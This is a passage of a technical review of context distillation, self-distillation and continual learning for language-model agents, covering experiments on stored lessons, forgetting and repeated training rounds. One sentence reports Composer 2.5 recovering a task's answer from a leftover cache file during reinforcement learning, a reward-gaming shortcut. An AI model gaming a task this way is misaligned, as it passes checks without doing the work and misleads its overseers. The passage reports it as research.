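The developer also has to decide when the deployed agent can stop using its notes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ENGRAM* on HotpotQA, with a model fine-tuned on stored experience. The training examples included the stored guidance, which context distillation would leave out. With all 600 records available, the model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 71.1. Removing nearly all the records right after training lowered the score to 66.8.

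The researchers then checked each of five skills separately, comparing the new model without the records to the original model with them. Three skills passed. Removing only the records for those skills cut the total by 55% and left the score at 70.9. A developer could likewise keep the debugging agent's note until the new model prints the loaded settings unprompted on a set of test jobs.

### How this differs from reinforcement learning

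Reinforcement learning gets its signal from a reward instead of a teacher. In the simplest version, the update for one attempt is

R × Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y_<t)

R is the reward for the whole attempt, and ∇ log p_θ is the direction in which to change the weights to make a token more likely. The same R multiplies every token. On-policy distillation with the reverse divergence replaces R with a separate score for each token. Ignoring each token's effect on later ones, the average update follows

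Σₜ [ log p₀(yₜ | e, x, y_<t) − log p_θ(yₜ | x, y_<t) ] × ∇ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y_<t)

where e is the lesson. The score is positive when the teacher considers the token more likely than the student does. In the mail service example, treating each command as one token, editing the file again scores ln(0.10 / 0.75) = −2.01, and printing the loaded settings scores ln(0.90 / 0.25) = 1.28.

Suppose the agent edits the file four more times before it prints the settings and solves the problem. A reward of 1 for success raises the probability of all its commands, including the four useless edits. Distillation can make those edits less likely after a single attempt, whereas reinforcement learning needs many attempts to detect that the ones without the edits do better.

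The company Cursor uses both methods to train its coding agent. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model without the hint to match the predictions it makes for that turn with the hint in context. Reinforcement learning continues over the whole attempt. Cursor also runs reinforcement learning on feedback from its users. It can produce a new version of the model this way in about five hours, but the feedback is noisy and progress requires large batches.

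Zhou and colleagues compared their loop with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that made eight attempts at each task and used the simulation's success signal as the reward. On ALFWorld, distillation from one attempt per task did slightly better than GRPO with the 8-billion-parameter model (76.6% against 75.5%) but worse with the 14-billion-parameter model (79.6% against 82.6%). Distillation also depended partly on outcomes, because the software used the success signal to choose past trajectories for the teacher, and a benchmark score determined when the teacher stopped changing.

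*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* shows that training with the reverse divergence can make worse actions more likely, even when the better-informed teacher earns higher rewards than the student. The paper proves that forward cross-entropy, which has the same gradient as the forward divergence, allows steady improvement. OEL uses the reverse divergence, while Zhou and colleagues use the forward one.

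Distillation also has no check on whether the lesson is true. If the debugging agent's lesson were that tests usually need several edits, the teacher would favour another edit, and the student would learn to make one. The loss would fall just as it does with a true lesson. A reward for passing the test quickly would eventually discourage the habit, because repeated edits don't fix the problem. But rewards can also teach the wrong thing. For example, during reinforcement learning, Composer 2.5 was asked to rebuild a deleted feature of a program, and it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file.

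## Which parts of experience weights can hold

Even a true lesson may not apply everywhere. The debugging agent should run the build script in the payment service, but the script changes nothing in a project that reads its settings file directly. Training might teach the agent to run the script everywhere, or at random, instead of only where it helps.

In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) distinguishes marginal knowledge, a correction that helps on average across situations, from conditional knowledge, a correction that depends on the situation. Tu argues that weights absorb marginal knowledge and that conditional knowledge belongs in the context.

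### When an average helps

Suppose a robot arm misses its target by an amount that depends on the room. If half the rooms need a correction of +10 cm and half need −10 cm, the best single correction is 0, which doesn't reduce the error in any room. If half need −20 cm and half need −10 cm, a single correction of −15 cm reduces the error to 5 cm in every room.

A student that matches probabilities would not settle on 0 in the first case. If it can't tell the rooms apart, it learns to choose +10 half the time and −10 half the time. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the general result for the forward divergence:

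best student: p(a | z) = average over r of p₀(a | r, z)

smallest possible loss = I(A; R | Z)

Here z is what the student sees, r is the teacher's extra context and a is the next token. The conditional mutual information I(A; R | Z) measures how much the extra context reveals about the teacher's next token beyond what the student can see. In the example it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and training cannot remove it. But if each kind of room has a different wall colour that the student can see, the student can learn a different correction for each colour, and the loss can fall to zero.

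A fixed text, such as a system prompt, leaves no such remainder because r is the same for every task. If software instead selects notes separately for each task, the student has to infer from the task alone the information those notes would have provided.

### A robot arm with and without its memories

Tu's experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to come within 5 cm of a cube. Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, looked at the scene and chose where the arm should move, for up to 40 rounds. After each attempt, it wrote a lesson. At the start of a new attempt, software found the most similar past attempts and put their lessons and opening camera images in the context. The model succeeded in 49% of attempts with these memories and 22% without them.

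Tu then trained four students, each a rank-16 LoRA adapter on the same model. All four used the same record of the memory-using teacher's work, with 992 good rounds to imitate and 1,799 bad ones to avoid. They differed in what they learned to write before each action. Each student made 100 attempts without memories and 100 with the teacher's stored memories in context:

| What the student learned to write | Successes without memories | Successes with memories |
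|---|---|---|
| No training (original model) | 22 | 48 |
| Actions only | 25 | 53 |
| Reasoning and actions | 15 | 49 |
| Lessons and actions | 19 | 55 |
| Lessons, reasoning and actions | 26 | 53 |

Tu registered the hypotheses and main tests before training. In the first test, the difference between the student that learned to write everything and the one that learned only actions was 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −11 to +13. The test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a 10-point gain, the minimum Tu had set. Tu therefore withdrew the claim that the memories were stored in the weights, but did not conclude that weights can't hold them.

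Adding memories had a much clearer effect. In the registered comparison, the reasoning student with memories scored 49 and the fully trained student without them scored 26. Memories raised the reasoning student's own score by 34 points with no change to its weights. Tu labels this second comparison exploratory because it was not among the registered tests, but the other three students also gained 27 to 36 points. The original model did about as well with memories as the students did, so training added nothing detectable.

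The 1-point difference is limited evidence about context distillation because both students imitated actions the teacher had chosen with memories in context. The comparison therefore measures only the benefit of also learning to write out the lessons. Stronger evidence is that none of the students clearly beat the original model without memories, although the original model's 22 successes came from a different set of starting positions.

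In the arm's first move, the students moved sideways about as far on average as the teacher did with memories, and less far than the teacher did without them. However, the students' moves did not follow the correction that each attempt needed, while moves made with memories in context did, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.49. This fits Tu's account, in which the students learned the average correction and retrieval supplied the specific one.

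Tu limits the conclusion to this training recipe, task, amount of data and adapter size. The comparison is also unequal, because the students learned the lessons only as text while retrieval supplied images too. On a harder task with fewer stored memories, retrieval raised successes only from 14 to 20 out of 100, which could be due to chance.

### When the input already gives the answer

A student may also store little because it doesn't need to store more. In *Prior-as-Skill*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about which of two steps came first in a task. The main tests used made-up tasks, with each step pictured as a word card. The teacher read the order as text, while the student saw the pictures. Each task had a usual order, but some runs didn't follow it.

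When the student saw all the pictures during training, it could match the teacher by reading them, and its weights stored almost no order. The researchers then tested students with few or no pictures, where memory had to fill the gap, and with all the pictures in an unusual order, where memory gave the wrong answer. These are accuracies in per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Few or no pictures | All pictures, unusual order |
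|---|---|---|
| All pictures shown | 51.1 | 98.3 |
| Random subsets shown | 56.0 | 95.6 |
| Usual order distilled into the weights | 69.1 | 83.8 |
| All pictures shown, order counted outside the weights | 73.5 | 96.5 |

The students that remembered more of the usual order were also more likely to report it when the pictures showed a different order. A student trained on correct answers gained 5.7 points with few pictures and lost none on unusual orders, but every student that gained more than 10 points lost at least 6.5 on unusual orders.

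Lin and colleagues model a student's preference for the usual order as

z = e + π × (1 − ρv)

where e is the evidence from the pictures and π is the strength of the stored order. v is 1 if both steps are visible and 0 otherwise, and ρ measures how well the student switches its memory off when they are. The student chooses the usual order when z is positive. Suppose the pictures favour the unusual order with e = −0.5, and the stored order has a strength of 0.9. With ρ = 1, z is −0.5 and the answer is right. With ρ = 0, z is +0.4 and memory overrides the pictures. In 31 of the 34 cases where the measurement was informative, the results were consistent with ρ = 0.

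Training did not discourage the students from relying on memory, because most examples followed the usual order and using memory lowered the loss even when the pictures were enough. To fix this, the researchers keep the order in a table of counts. If X came before Y in k of n training runs, the table gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that it will do so again. The model checks whether both steps are visible, then answers from the pictures if they are and from the table if not. This works because the order of two steps is easy to count, but most lessons from an agent's log are hard to reduce to counts.

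The debugging agent could run into both problems. If every settings file in its practice jobs began with a comment telling the reader to run the build script, the student could match the teacher by reading the comment, and might never learn to run the script when the comment is missing. If the practice jobs had no such comments but nearly all needed the script, the student might run it even in a project whose instructions advise against it.

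### Conditional lessons that come up often

Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, found that some conditional knowledge worked better in the weights than in the context. They split the records of agents operating phone apps into four kinds of item. They then either retrieved the items into the context or fine-tuned the model on them, and compared success on new tasks. Before training, they also measured recurrence and state dependence. Recurrence is the share of unrelated tasks in the same app where an item comes up again. State dependence is near 0 if an item still holds on a roughly similar screen, and higher if it needs an almost identical one.

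| Kind of item | Recurrence | State dependence | Advantage of weights over context, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a button is | 0.39 | 0.10 | +4.9 |
| A short run of steps | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.2 |
| What must be true before an action works | 0.32 | 0.56 | −4.1 |
| An action that failed, with one that worked | 0.45 | 0.53 | +1.5 |

The last row covers what Wu and colleagues call lessons. Lessons depend on the state about as much as the preconditions in the row above, yet they did slightly better in the weights. When the researchers split lessons and preconditions by how often they recurred, the frequent half of each did better in the weights and the rare half did better in the context, for all three models they tested. Frequent preconditions did 2.9 points better in the weights than in the context, and rare ones did 2.1 points worse.

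The evidence on lessons is weaker than the rest. Their advantage was small, and its confidence interval included zero in half of the comparisons. The researchers also trained lessons by a different method, using pairs of better and worse actions, which may explain part of the result. Tu suggests that these lessons may have been general rules, unlike the robot's, but their measured dependence on state is evidence against this.

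Storing recurring items in the weights can also hurt performance when those items change, a drawback similar to the one Lin and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues trained agents on one version of a set of apps and gave them notes for the next version. The notes alone raised success by 3.3 points, but agents that also had the outdated training scored 2.7 to 12.7 points lower than agents with only the notes.

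### Why the transfer fails

A neural network's weights determine how its output depends on its input, so they can hold conditional rules. In Snell and colleagues' experiment with shuffled indices, for example, a distilled student learned to do a different task for each index it saw. Tu's claim that weights can only approximate a conditional rule with a constant is therefore too strong for neural networks. The problem more likely lies in how the student learned than in the weights themselves.

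Tu's students may have had too few examples. The 992 good rounds covered a continuous range of cube positions, so each situation had few examples, and Tu acknowledges that a conditional rule needs far more data than an average does. Wu and colleagues tested part of this idea by copying every short run of steps eight times before fine-tuning. This shrank the disadvantage of the weights from 4.2 points to 0.8, whereas a learning rate ten times higher only reduced it to 3.3. The copies gave the model more updates on each item but no new situations, so having too few updates per item explains much of the failure in that experiment. The result doesn't show whether more varied examples would close the rest of the gap.

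The adapter could also be too small, although raw storage is unlikely to have been the limit. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorise random tokens, which they stored at 2 to 3.4 bits per trained number. At rank 16, the adapter for one 4,096-by-4,096 table has 131,072 numbers, which at 2 bits each could store about 262,000 bits. Storing 992 corrections at 10 bits each would take fewer than 10,000 bits, and Tu's adapters covered many such tables. But Tan and colleagues measured memorisation, mostly in very small models, and learning a rule that works in new situations may need more capacity. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that adapters of higher rank memorise more, so rank could matter for an agent with much more to remember.

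Finally, the student may be unable to detect the information a lesson depends on. Tu's students received camera images, but training did not change the part of the model that processes images. A separate image model chose which memories to retrieve, and the students may not have been able to detect the differences it used.

Experiments in other settings also support this explanation. Hossain and colleagues cut a 1.7-billion-parameter model's attempts at mathematics problems short and had the model finish them. Putting a reference solution in context raised accuracy from 37% to 77% when the original attempt had failed, but only from 95% to 99% when it had succeeded. The researchers then trained only on successful attempts, where the student needed the hidden solution less. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.2 points, compared with 0.1 for the standard method, though the new method also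 had to generate many more attempts. However, a mathematics problem contains the information needed to determine its answer, so these students may have lacked skill more than information.

*DAPD* (2026) tested the effect of missing information more directly. Giving the student a full answer to read, with the teacher unchanged, prevented much of the damage from training. The paper concludes that the damage came from the mismatch in information and not from the teacher's quality alone. But removing the mismatch can remove what there is to learn. In *DOPD* (2026), students that shared the teacher's privileged context improved less than students in ordinary on-policy distillation, where neither student nor teacher had that context.

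### Telling the explanations apart

To separate these explanations, someone could repeat the robot experiment and change one thing at a time:

| Change | What an improvement without memories would suggest |
|---|---|
| Train on the same rounds more often | The students had too little practice |
| Add rounds with new cube positions | They had seen too few situations |
| Raise the adapter's rank, or train all the weights | The adapter was too small |
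| State the deciding fact in the student's input, in training and in use | The students could not see what the correction depended on |
| Add more cases where the average correction is wrong | Training gave them too little reason to learn the exceptions |

The success rate alone would be a poor measure, because with 100 attempts per student, Tu needed a difference of about 14 points for a significant result. Checking whether the first move follows the required correction would test for conditional knowledge more directly. An experiment should first check whether the students have access to the fact that determines when the correction applies. If they don't, neither more practice nor a larger adapter will teach them when to apply it.

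## Whether gains accumulate over repeated rounds

Suppose the debugging agent trains every night on what it did that day. On Monday night it learns to run the build script, and on the following nights it trains on other jobs. Durable learning could then mean any of four things:

- On Tuesday, the agent runs the script without a note telling it to.
- On Friday, after three more nights of training on other jobs, it still runs the script.
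- Each night adds to what the agent could already do, so it is better at its work on Friday than it was on Tuesday.
- The agent stays as good as it was at everything else, such as following instructions and answering general questions.

Most of the results in the earlier sections come from a single round of distillation. OEL repeated its training for only two or three rounds. Snell and colleagues used shuffled indices to test whether new training could replace an old association, not whether the model would keep it.

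### Five rounds on the same six games

The largest reported gain over repeated rounds comes from Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*. They wanted agents to learn from few attempts, because attempts can be slow or expensive in real work. Their method, Experience Distillation, has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task several times, with the record of its earlier attempts in context.
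2. The software condenses the full record for the teacher to read.
3. The software goes through the record again and stops at each point where the agent acted. The teacher reasons at length and writes what it would do there. Nobody carries out this action, and the software moves on to the next recorded point.
4. The student trains to produce the teacher's reasoning and actions without the condensed record.

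This is off-policy distillation without soft labels. Matching the teacher's full probabilities instead gave almost the same average game score (43.4 against 43.1).

They tested the method on 749 software repairs and six text adventure games, using ByteDance's in-house models. The software column gives the percentage of repairs that succeeded on a single try, and the games column gives the average percentage of the maximum score:

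| Method | Software | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No training and no record | 5.3 | 18.5 |
| Record in context | 76.4 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the record | 8.0 | 17.8 |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4 | 43.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, best result | 17.7 | 29.9 |

The student kept 65% of the record's benefit on software tasks and 93% on the games. Reinforcement learning used about 505 attempts per software task, 9.6 times as many as Experience Distillation. On the games, it used 57 times as many. The researchers also tried an on-policy version of Experience Distillation on two games, where it kept only 9% and 0.4% of the benefit, probably because of the same limit that Hao and colleagues found on problems the student never solved.

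The conditions on software were favourable because the student was tested on problems whose working solutions were in its training records. The researchers had kept only records in which the agent eventually fixed the problem. On 494 other software tasks, the success rate rose from 4.6% to 8.8%, so some of the learning transferred, but most of the 46-point gain was specific to the tasks in the records.

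In each round of the repeated test, the agent played each of six games four times, then trained once on all the records. It started the next round without those records in its context. After five rounds, or 20 attempts per game, its average score had risen from 7.1 to 47.0, so the gain survived without them.

It is harder to tell how much the repetition added. A single round may account for most of the rise, because the paper's single-round results for the same six games average about 39, mostly from records of 6 to 12 attempts. The comparison is rough, because the starting score for these games is 14.7 when calculated from the paper's other tables but 7.1 in the repeated test, which may have used a different starting model or different conditions.

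Every round also used the same six games, so the agent could keep practising its earlier lessons. The debugging agent would get the same practice if it worked on the payment service every day, but not if it moved to another project. The repeated test measured only game scores, so it does not show whether the agent would retain the lessons after training on something else, or whether its other abilities got worse.

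### Three rounds of web research

Repeated training can also leave an agent worse than it started. In *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds with agents that answer questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. In each round, as in OEL, they extracted lessons from the agents' trajectories and distilled them into the model's weights.

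The researchers compared two kinds of lesson. Specific lessons recorded details of one trajectory, and 94% of them contained names or phrases from the original question. General lessons described search strategies and common mistakes. With on-policy training, the specific lessons helped in the first round, but scores then fell below those of the untrained model. General lessons worked better in later rounds, so the researchers used them in the other comparisons.

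They also varied how the teacher received the lessons. It got either the whole set at the start of a task or a new selection at each step, chosen by a language model to suit what the agent had done so far. These are the percentages of correct answers on WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information on websites, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 16.6% before training:

| Lessons written by | Supplied to the teacher | Training text by | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
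|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | All at once | Teacher | 21.0 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| Qwen | Step by step | Teacher | 29.0 | 28.5 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | All at once | Teacher | 25.9 | 31.0 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | All at once | Student | 29.0 | 22.5 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Step by step | Teacher | 30.6 | 30.7 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Step by step | Student | 35.0 | 32.4 | 31.5 |

Selecting lessons at each step made the biggest difference. With that selection, on-policy training was ahead after one round but then declined, while off-policy training ended slightly above where it began. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Researchers who compared the methods after only one round would therefore have chosen on-policy training.

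Chen and colleagues conclude that off-policy training is more stable, but their results support this only when the teacher gets lessons step by step. When the teacher got all the lessons at once, the off-policy student did worse than the on-policy student by the third round. The off-policy method also kept only the teacher's successful attempts, which may explain part of its advantage. The paper is also inconsistent about the teacher. In the main text, the teacher is the current model with lessons in context, but according to the appendix, DeepSeek-V4 generated the teacher's trajectories. If the appendix is right, some of the gain may come from learning from a stronger model.

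Even in the most stable setting, later rounds added little. The first round raised the WebWalkerQA score by 14 points, and the next two together added 2.5. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the score rose from 13.6% to 29.8% in the first round and reached 33.3% by the third. Scores hardly changed on a harder test of browsing in Chinese. The gain mostly held without the lessons in context, but the evidence that it kept growing is weak. All the rounds drew on the same pool of training questions, and all the tests involved research questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model would retain lessons from an earlier kind of task or keep its unrelated abilities.

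### How errors build up from round to round

Repeated rounds are a form of recursive distillation, in which the student from one round becomes the teacher in the next, with new lessons in its context. The next round therefore works well only if the student can still use lessons given in context. Training can damage this ability even while the student's ordinary scores are rising.

This happened with the DeepSeek lessons supplied all at once. After the second round of off-policy training, the model scored 31.0% without lessons, its best result in that setting, but only 14.1% with the new lessons in context. It then taught the third round with those lessons in context, and its student scored 12.8% without them. Across the four off-policy settings in the table, a model's score with lessons was within four points of the next student's score without them in all eight cases where the paper gives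 both. A developer could therefore test the next teacher before training on it, and stop if the lessons no longer help.

Much of the damage comes from models answering questions without using a tool first. By the third round, models trained with all the lessons at once did this on 64% of questions, while models trained with step-by-step lessons never did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the teacher received advice about finishing a task when it should still have been searching.

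A small bias can grow quickly this way. Suppose a model answers without searching 5% of the time, and reading its lessons doubles the odds that it does so. If each student matches its teacher exactly, the odds double every round:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without searching | 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% | 46% | 63% |

(The numbers are invented.) The distillation loss reaches zero in every round because the student copies its teacher perfectly. If the original model were the teacher each time, the rate would stay at 10%. But a fixed teacher can't pass on what the student learned in earlier rounds, so later rounds can add less.

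Mistakes can also enter through the teacher's text. Gou and colleagues describe a repair to a mapping program that took the agent six attempts. They print four decisions that the teacher wrote for the student to copy, and two of them revisit ideas the agent had tried and abandoned. The student still fixed the program in all ten tests, so the bad advice did no visible harm in one round. However, the record of those ideas failing does not carry over to the next round. The training loss would not reveal this problem. In one of their comparisons, further training at a high learning rate lowered the loss but made the student worse at the task.

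### Learning different tasks in turn

To find out whether the agent would still run the build script on Friday, someone has to train it on something else and test it again. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* on three tasks: science questions, choosing the right software tool for a request, and medical questions. Their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), is on-policy context distillation in which the privileged context is a demonstration, meaning an expert's answer to the same question.

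The paper derives the method using reverse KL but reports that forward KL worked best in practice. In the tool task, the untrained model was right 42% of the time without the expert's answer in context and 100% of the time with it. The model with the answer in context acts as the teacher, and an agent learning from its own work seldom has a teacher this reliable.

When SDFT trained one model on the three tasks in turn, the model improved on each new task and kept its performance on the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each task fell as soon as training moved to the next. SDFT therefore did well on three of the four meanings of durability: the model kept its skills without the demonstrations, retained them through later training, and added new ones. The skills were unrelated, though, so the test doesn't show whether learning one task made the next easier, as an agent's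 experience ideally would.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the fourth meaning, the effect on other abilities, most fully after training on single tasks. Other abilities here means the average of six established tests, on which the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 65.5%:

| Task learned | Score before | After fine-tuning | After SDFT | Other abilities after fine-tuning | Other abilities after SDFT |
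|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

After SDFT on science, the score for following precise instructions fell more than the average score did, from 74.3% to 66.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 35.3%. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that SDFT still causes some forgetting. Training with SDFT also took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

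SDFT needs a model that can learn well from a demonstration in context. On the science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with ordinary fine-tuning. SDFT was ahead by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and 7 points at 14 billion. This trend suggests that SDFT may help bigger models more, but it comes from three sizes on one task and shows how much the models learned rather than how long they kept it.

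Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) later tested how far the advantage extends in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*. They did 1,200 training runs with different settings, using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were two from SDFT and three new ones, including arithmetic in base nine. Most versions of self-distillation forgot less than ordinary fine-tuning that had learned the same amount. Ordinary fine-tuning could usually learn more, but doing so lowered scores on general tests by 3 to 21 points. It did not learn more on the two SDFT tasks with the same Qwen model that Shenfeld and colleagues had used.

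Zuin and colleagues also found that forgetting was similar whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text, with a typical gap of under one point. This weakens Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation that training on the student's own text preserves old abilities, but it doesn't undermine their measurements. On tasks that contradicted the model's habits, such as base nine, using the teacher's text also raised the gain on the new task by a median of 8 points.

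### A teacher that follows the student

Errors can also build up within a single round if the teacher changes during training. In SDFT, the teacher's weights after each update are

new teacher = (1 − α) × old teacher + α × student

where α is the rate at which the teacher follows the student. With α = 0.02, the original weights still make up 13% of the teacher after 100 updates. With α = 0.25, they make up less than 6% after ten. With α = 1, the teacher is always the current student with extra context. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, that last choice made training unstable, because small random changes in the student went straight into its next targets. A frozen teacher was stable but taught less.

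Zuin and colleagues found that updating the teacher during training helped at low rates but did harm at higher ones. For the Qwen model, rates up to 0.10 generally did better than a frozen teacher. At 0.25, accuracy on every task ended at or below its level before training. The best rate depended on the task and the model, which would make it hard to choose a rate for an agent that regularly faces new kinds of tasks.

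The strongest evidence against relying on self-distillation comes from *Denser ≠ Better*. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on a longer sequence of subjects: mathematics, science, tool use and programming. They compared SDPO, a related method in which the teacher's extra context is feedback or a solution, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

With a frozen teacher, SDPO raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4% in the first stage, but it fell back to 34.4% after all four stages. Tool use fell from 48.9% before any training to 9.9% at the end, even though it was one of the tasks in the sequence. Scores for logic and general knowledge also ended below those of the original model. With α = 0.05, the model collapsed after the third stage and scored close to zero. GRPO raised the mathematics score less at first, to 44.7%, but finished above the original model in every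 category. SDPO's gains therefore survived removal of the context but did not meet the other three requirements.

SDFT and SDPO differ in their training tasks and in what the teacher sees, so it isn't clear why the model kept its skills under one and lost them under the other. Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for SDPO, which is that it moves the model further from its starting point than rewarding correct answers does. The reward is the same for every correct answer, whereas a teacher that has been shown one solution tends to favour its method and style, and the student has to change more to copy them.

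For example, suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, solves it by method B 30% of the time, and fails otherwise. Two kinds of training both raise its success rate to 90%:

| | Method A | Method B | Failure | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Smallest change that reaches 90% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Copying a teacher that has read method A | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

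Wang and colleagues prove that the extra distance equals the divergence between the two trained models, here 0.66 − 0.23 = 0.43 nats. *RL's Razor* found that a larger shift in a model's outputs predicted more forgetting, so the teacher's preference for one method could make the model lose old abilities without making it more successful. This risk is clearest when the teacher has a full solution. A general lesson, such as printing the loaded settings before another edit, leaves the model more choices and may require a smaller change.

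Two remedies helped when Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics alone. One was to update the teacher only every ten steps and freeze it in between. The average score on five tests was 71.8%, compared with 65.3% when the teacher was updated continuously by an equivalent amount. Copying the student completely every ten steps scored 72.9%, while keeping the teacher frozen throughout scored 71.9%. The other remedy was to average the trained weights with the original ones, which restored some of the lost reasoning and science ability but reduced the gain in mathematics. Neither result shows that the remedy would work over all four stages.

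### A few rounds against months of work

The experiments with repeated training ran for three to five rounds or stages. An agent that trained every night for six months would go through about 180 rounds, so a loss too small to notice in a short experiment could become serious. If each night's training erased 1% of what remained of a lesson, 97% would be left after three nights and 16% after 180. A test with a few hundred questions could easily miss the 3% loss after three nights.

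Losses may not compound so regularly. Lessons that recur get more practice, as in Gou and colleagues' games, and forgetting could level off. But the published runs are too short to tell a small steady loss from no loss.

The models were also small, at least where the papers give their size. Chen and colleagues used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues' largest had 14 billion, about a twentieth the size of the model used with *Internalizer*. Larger models may be better teachers because they learn more from context, but none of these studies tested whether they also keep more over many rounds.

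Months of real work would bring new projects, changes to old ones, and jobs where nobody knows whether the agent succeeded. A test closer to these conditions would give the agent different work each night and keep some of the first week's problems out of all later training. The researchers could retest the agent on those problems after 10, 50 and 100 rounds, without notes in context, and run the same general tests each time. They would also need to test a copy of the agent that kept its notes as text, to see whether the training had achieved anything the notes could not.

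## Whether learning on the job requires weight updates

If an agent can keep notes and read them back, it may not need nightly training at all. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that it does in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published in June 2026. With a few steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. Competence in many jobs comes from months of experience in one particular place.
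2. A context window and a set of notes can't hold that much experience, or the model can't make good use of it there.
3. Training can compress the experience into the weights, in a form that also helps with new cases.
4. So an agent that works effectively in the world over long periods needs consolidation, which turns experience into a lasting change to the weights.

### Six months on the job

People often say that a new employee is not worth the cost until about six months in. By then the employee knows how the parts of the organisation work together, whom to ask, and what usually goes wrong. Patel points out that this information can be learned only by doing the work, so no earlier training could have included it. He estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's computing goes into running models for users, and complains that running them does almost nothing to improve the models.

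AI companies hope to get around the problem by training models on millions of simulated tasks, until they can pick up whatever a job requires within one session. Patel doubts this will work because progress has been slow in computer use, such as ordering an item from a website. Success at these tasks is easy to check, as it is in programming, but they are harder to practice at scale. A thousand coding agents can try the same problem in identical copies of a program, while Amazon would block a thousand bots at its checkout. Nobody can rerun a court case or the founding of a business, and the result may take years, so an agent in those fields has to learn from a few real attempts. Progress in computer use may be slow for other reasons, though. Patel mentions that models see little good visual data in training and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

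A model may also need much less experience than a new employee because it starts out knowing more. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who doubts that frozen models can learn in an open-ended way, makes this point in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. A language model may have read two billion lines of code, which would take a person a hundred years of reading day and night. Byrnes thinks someone with that background wouldn't need to learn anything new to do programming tasks that take most people eight hours.

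The debugging agent could not learn about the payment service's undocumented build script by reading other people's code, so it does have to learn something on the job. But that lesson fits in one line of notes. Nobody has measured how much of an employee's first six months goes into learning such particulars and how much goes into learning skills a model already has.

### Fitting the experience into text

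Patel raises an obvious objection to his own argument: six months of work might one day fit in the context window. Suppose an agent reads and writes a million tokens on each of 130 working days. With the cache of Llama-3-70B, which takes 327,680 bytes per token, the whole record needs

130,000,000 × 327,680 bytes = 42.6 TB

That is about 300 times the size of the model's weights, and the record is 130 times longer than a million-token window. Patel expects better designs to shrink the cache and doesn't think network design is the main obstacle.

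An employee doesn't remember every line of every log, so an agent may not need to either. Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) argues that agents should learn mainly by editing their notes. (Letta sells memory software for agents.) It writes an agent's average loss over N tasks as

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( (Cᵢ, θᵢ), Tᵢ )

where Tᵢ is the i-th task, θᵢ is the model's weights at that point and Cᵢ is its context. Traditional continual learning lowers L by changing θ, but an agent can also lower it by changing C.

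Letta concedes that the usual way of learning without weight updates works badly. Most agents append everything to a log until the context window is full, then summarise it, and the summary can drop an important detail without warning. Letta proposes that the agent use idle time to look for contradictions in its notes, draw general rules from single events and rewrite its own standing instructions. If an edit makes things worse, someone can restore the previous version of the file.

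Patel replies that notes can't pass on a skill. He imagines a series of students who each pick up a saxophone for the first time, play badly, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to the next beginner. None of them would ever play well. But a language model is rarely a complete beginner. And in the closest experiment to this analogy, Tu's tests with a simulated robot arm, stored memories in the context more than doubled the success rate, while training on the same experience had no detectable effect.

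Finding the right note is a more practical difficulty. The debugging agent will find its note about the build script if it searches for "settings file", but it may miss the note if the symptom is a payment that times out, because that has no obvious connection to settings. An agent that had learned the connection in its weights wouldn't have to search.

### A textbook that the model can't follow

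Byrnes's deeper reason for doubting notes is that keeping track of information differs from gaining knowledge, by which he means new ways of understanding the world. A person gains knowledge by spending twenty years in a field, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, gained it by playing over a million games against itself. Byrnes argues that no set of notes could give a 15-year-old the knowledge of a 35-year-old expert.

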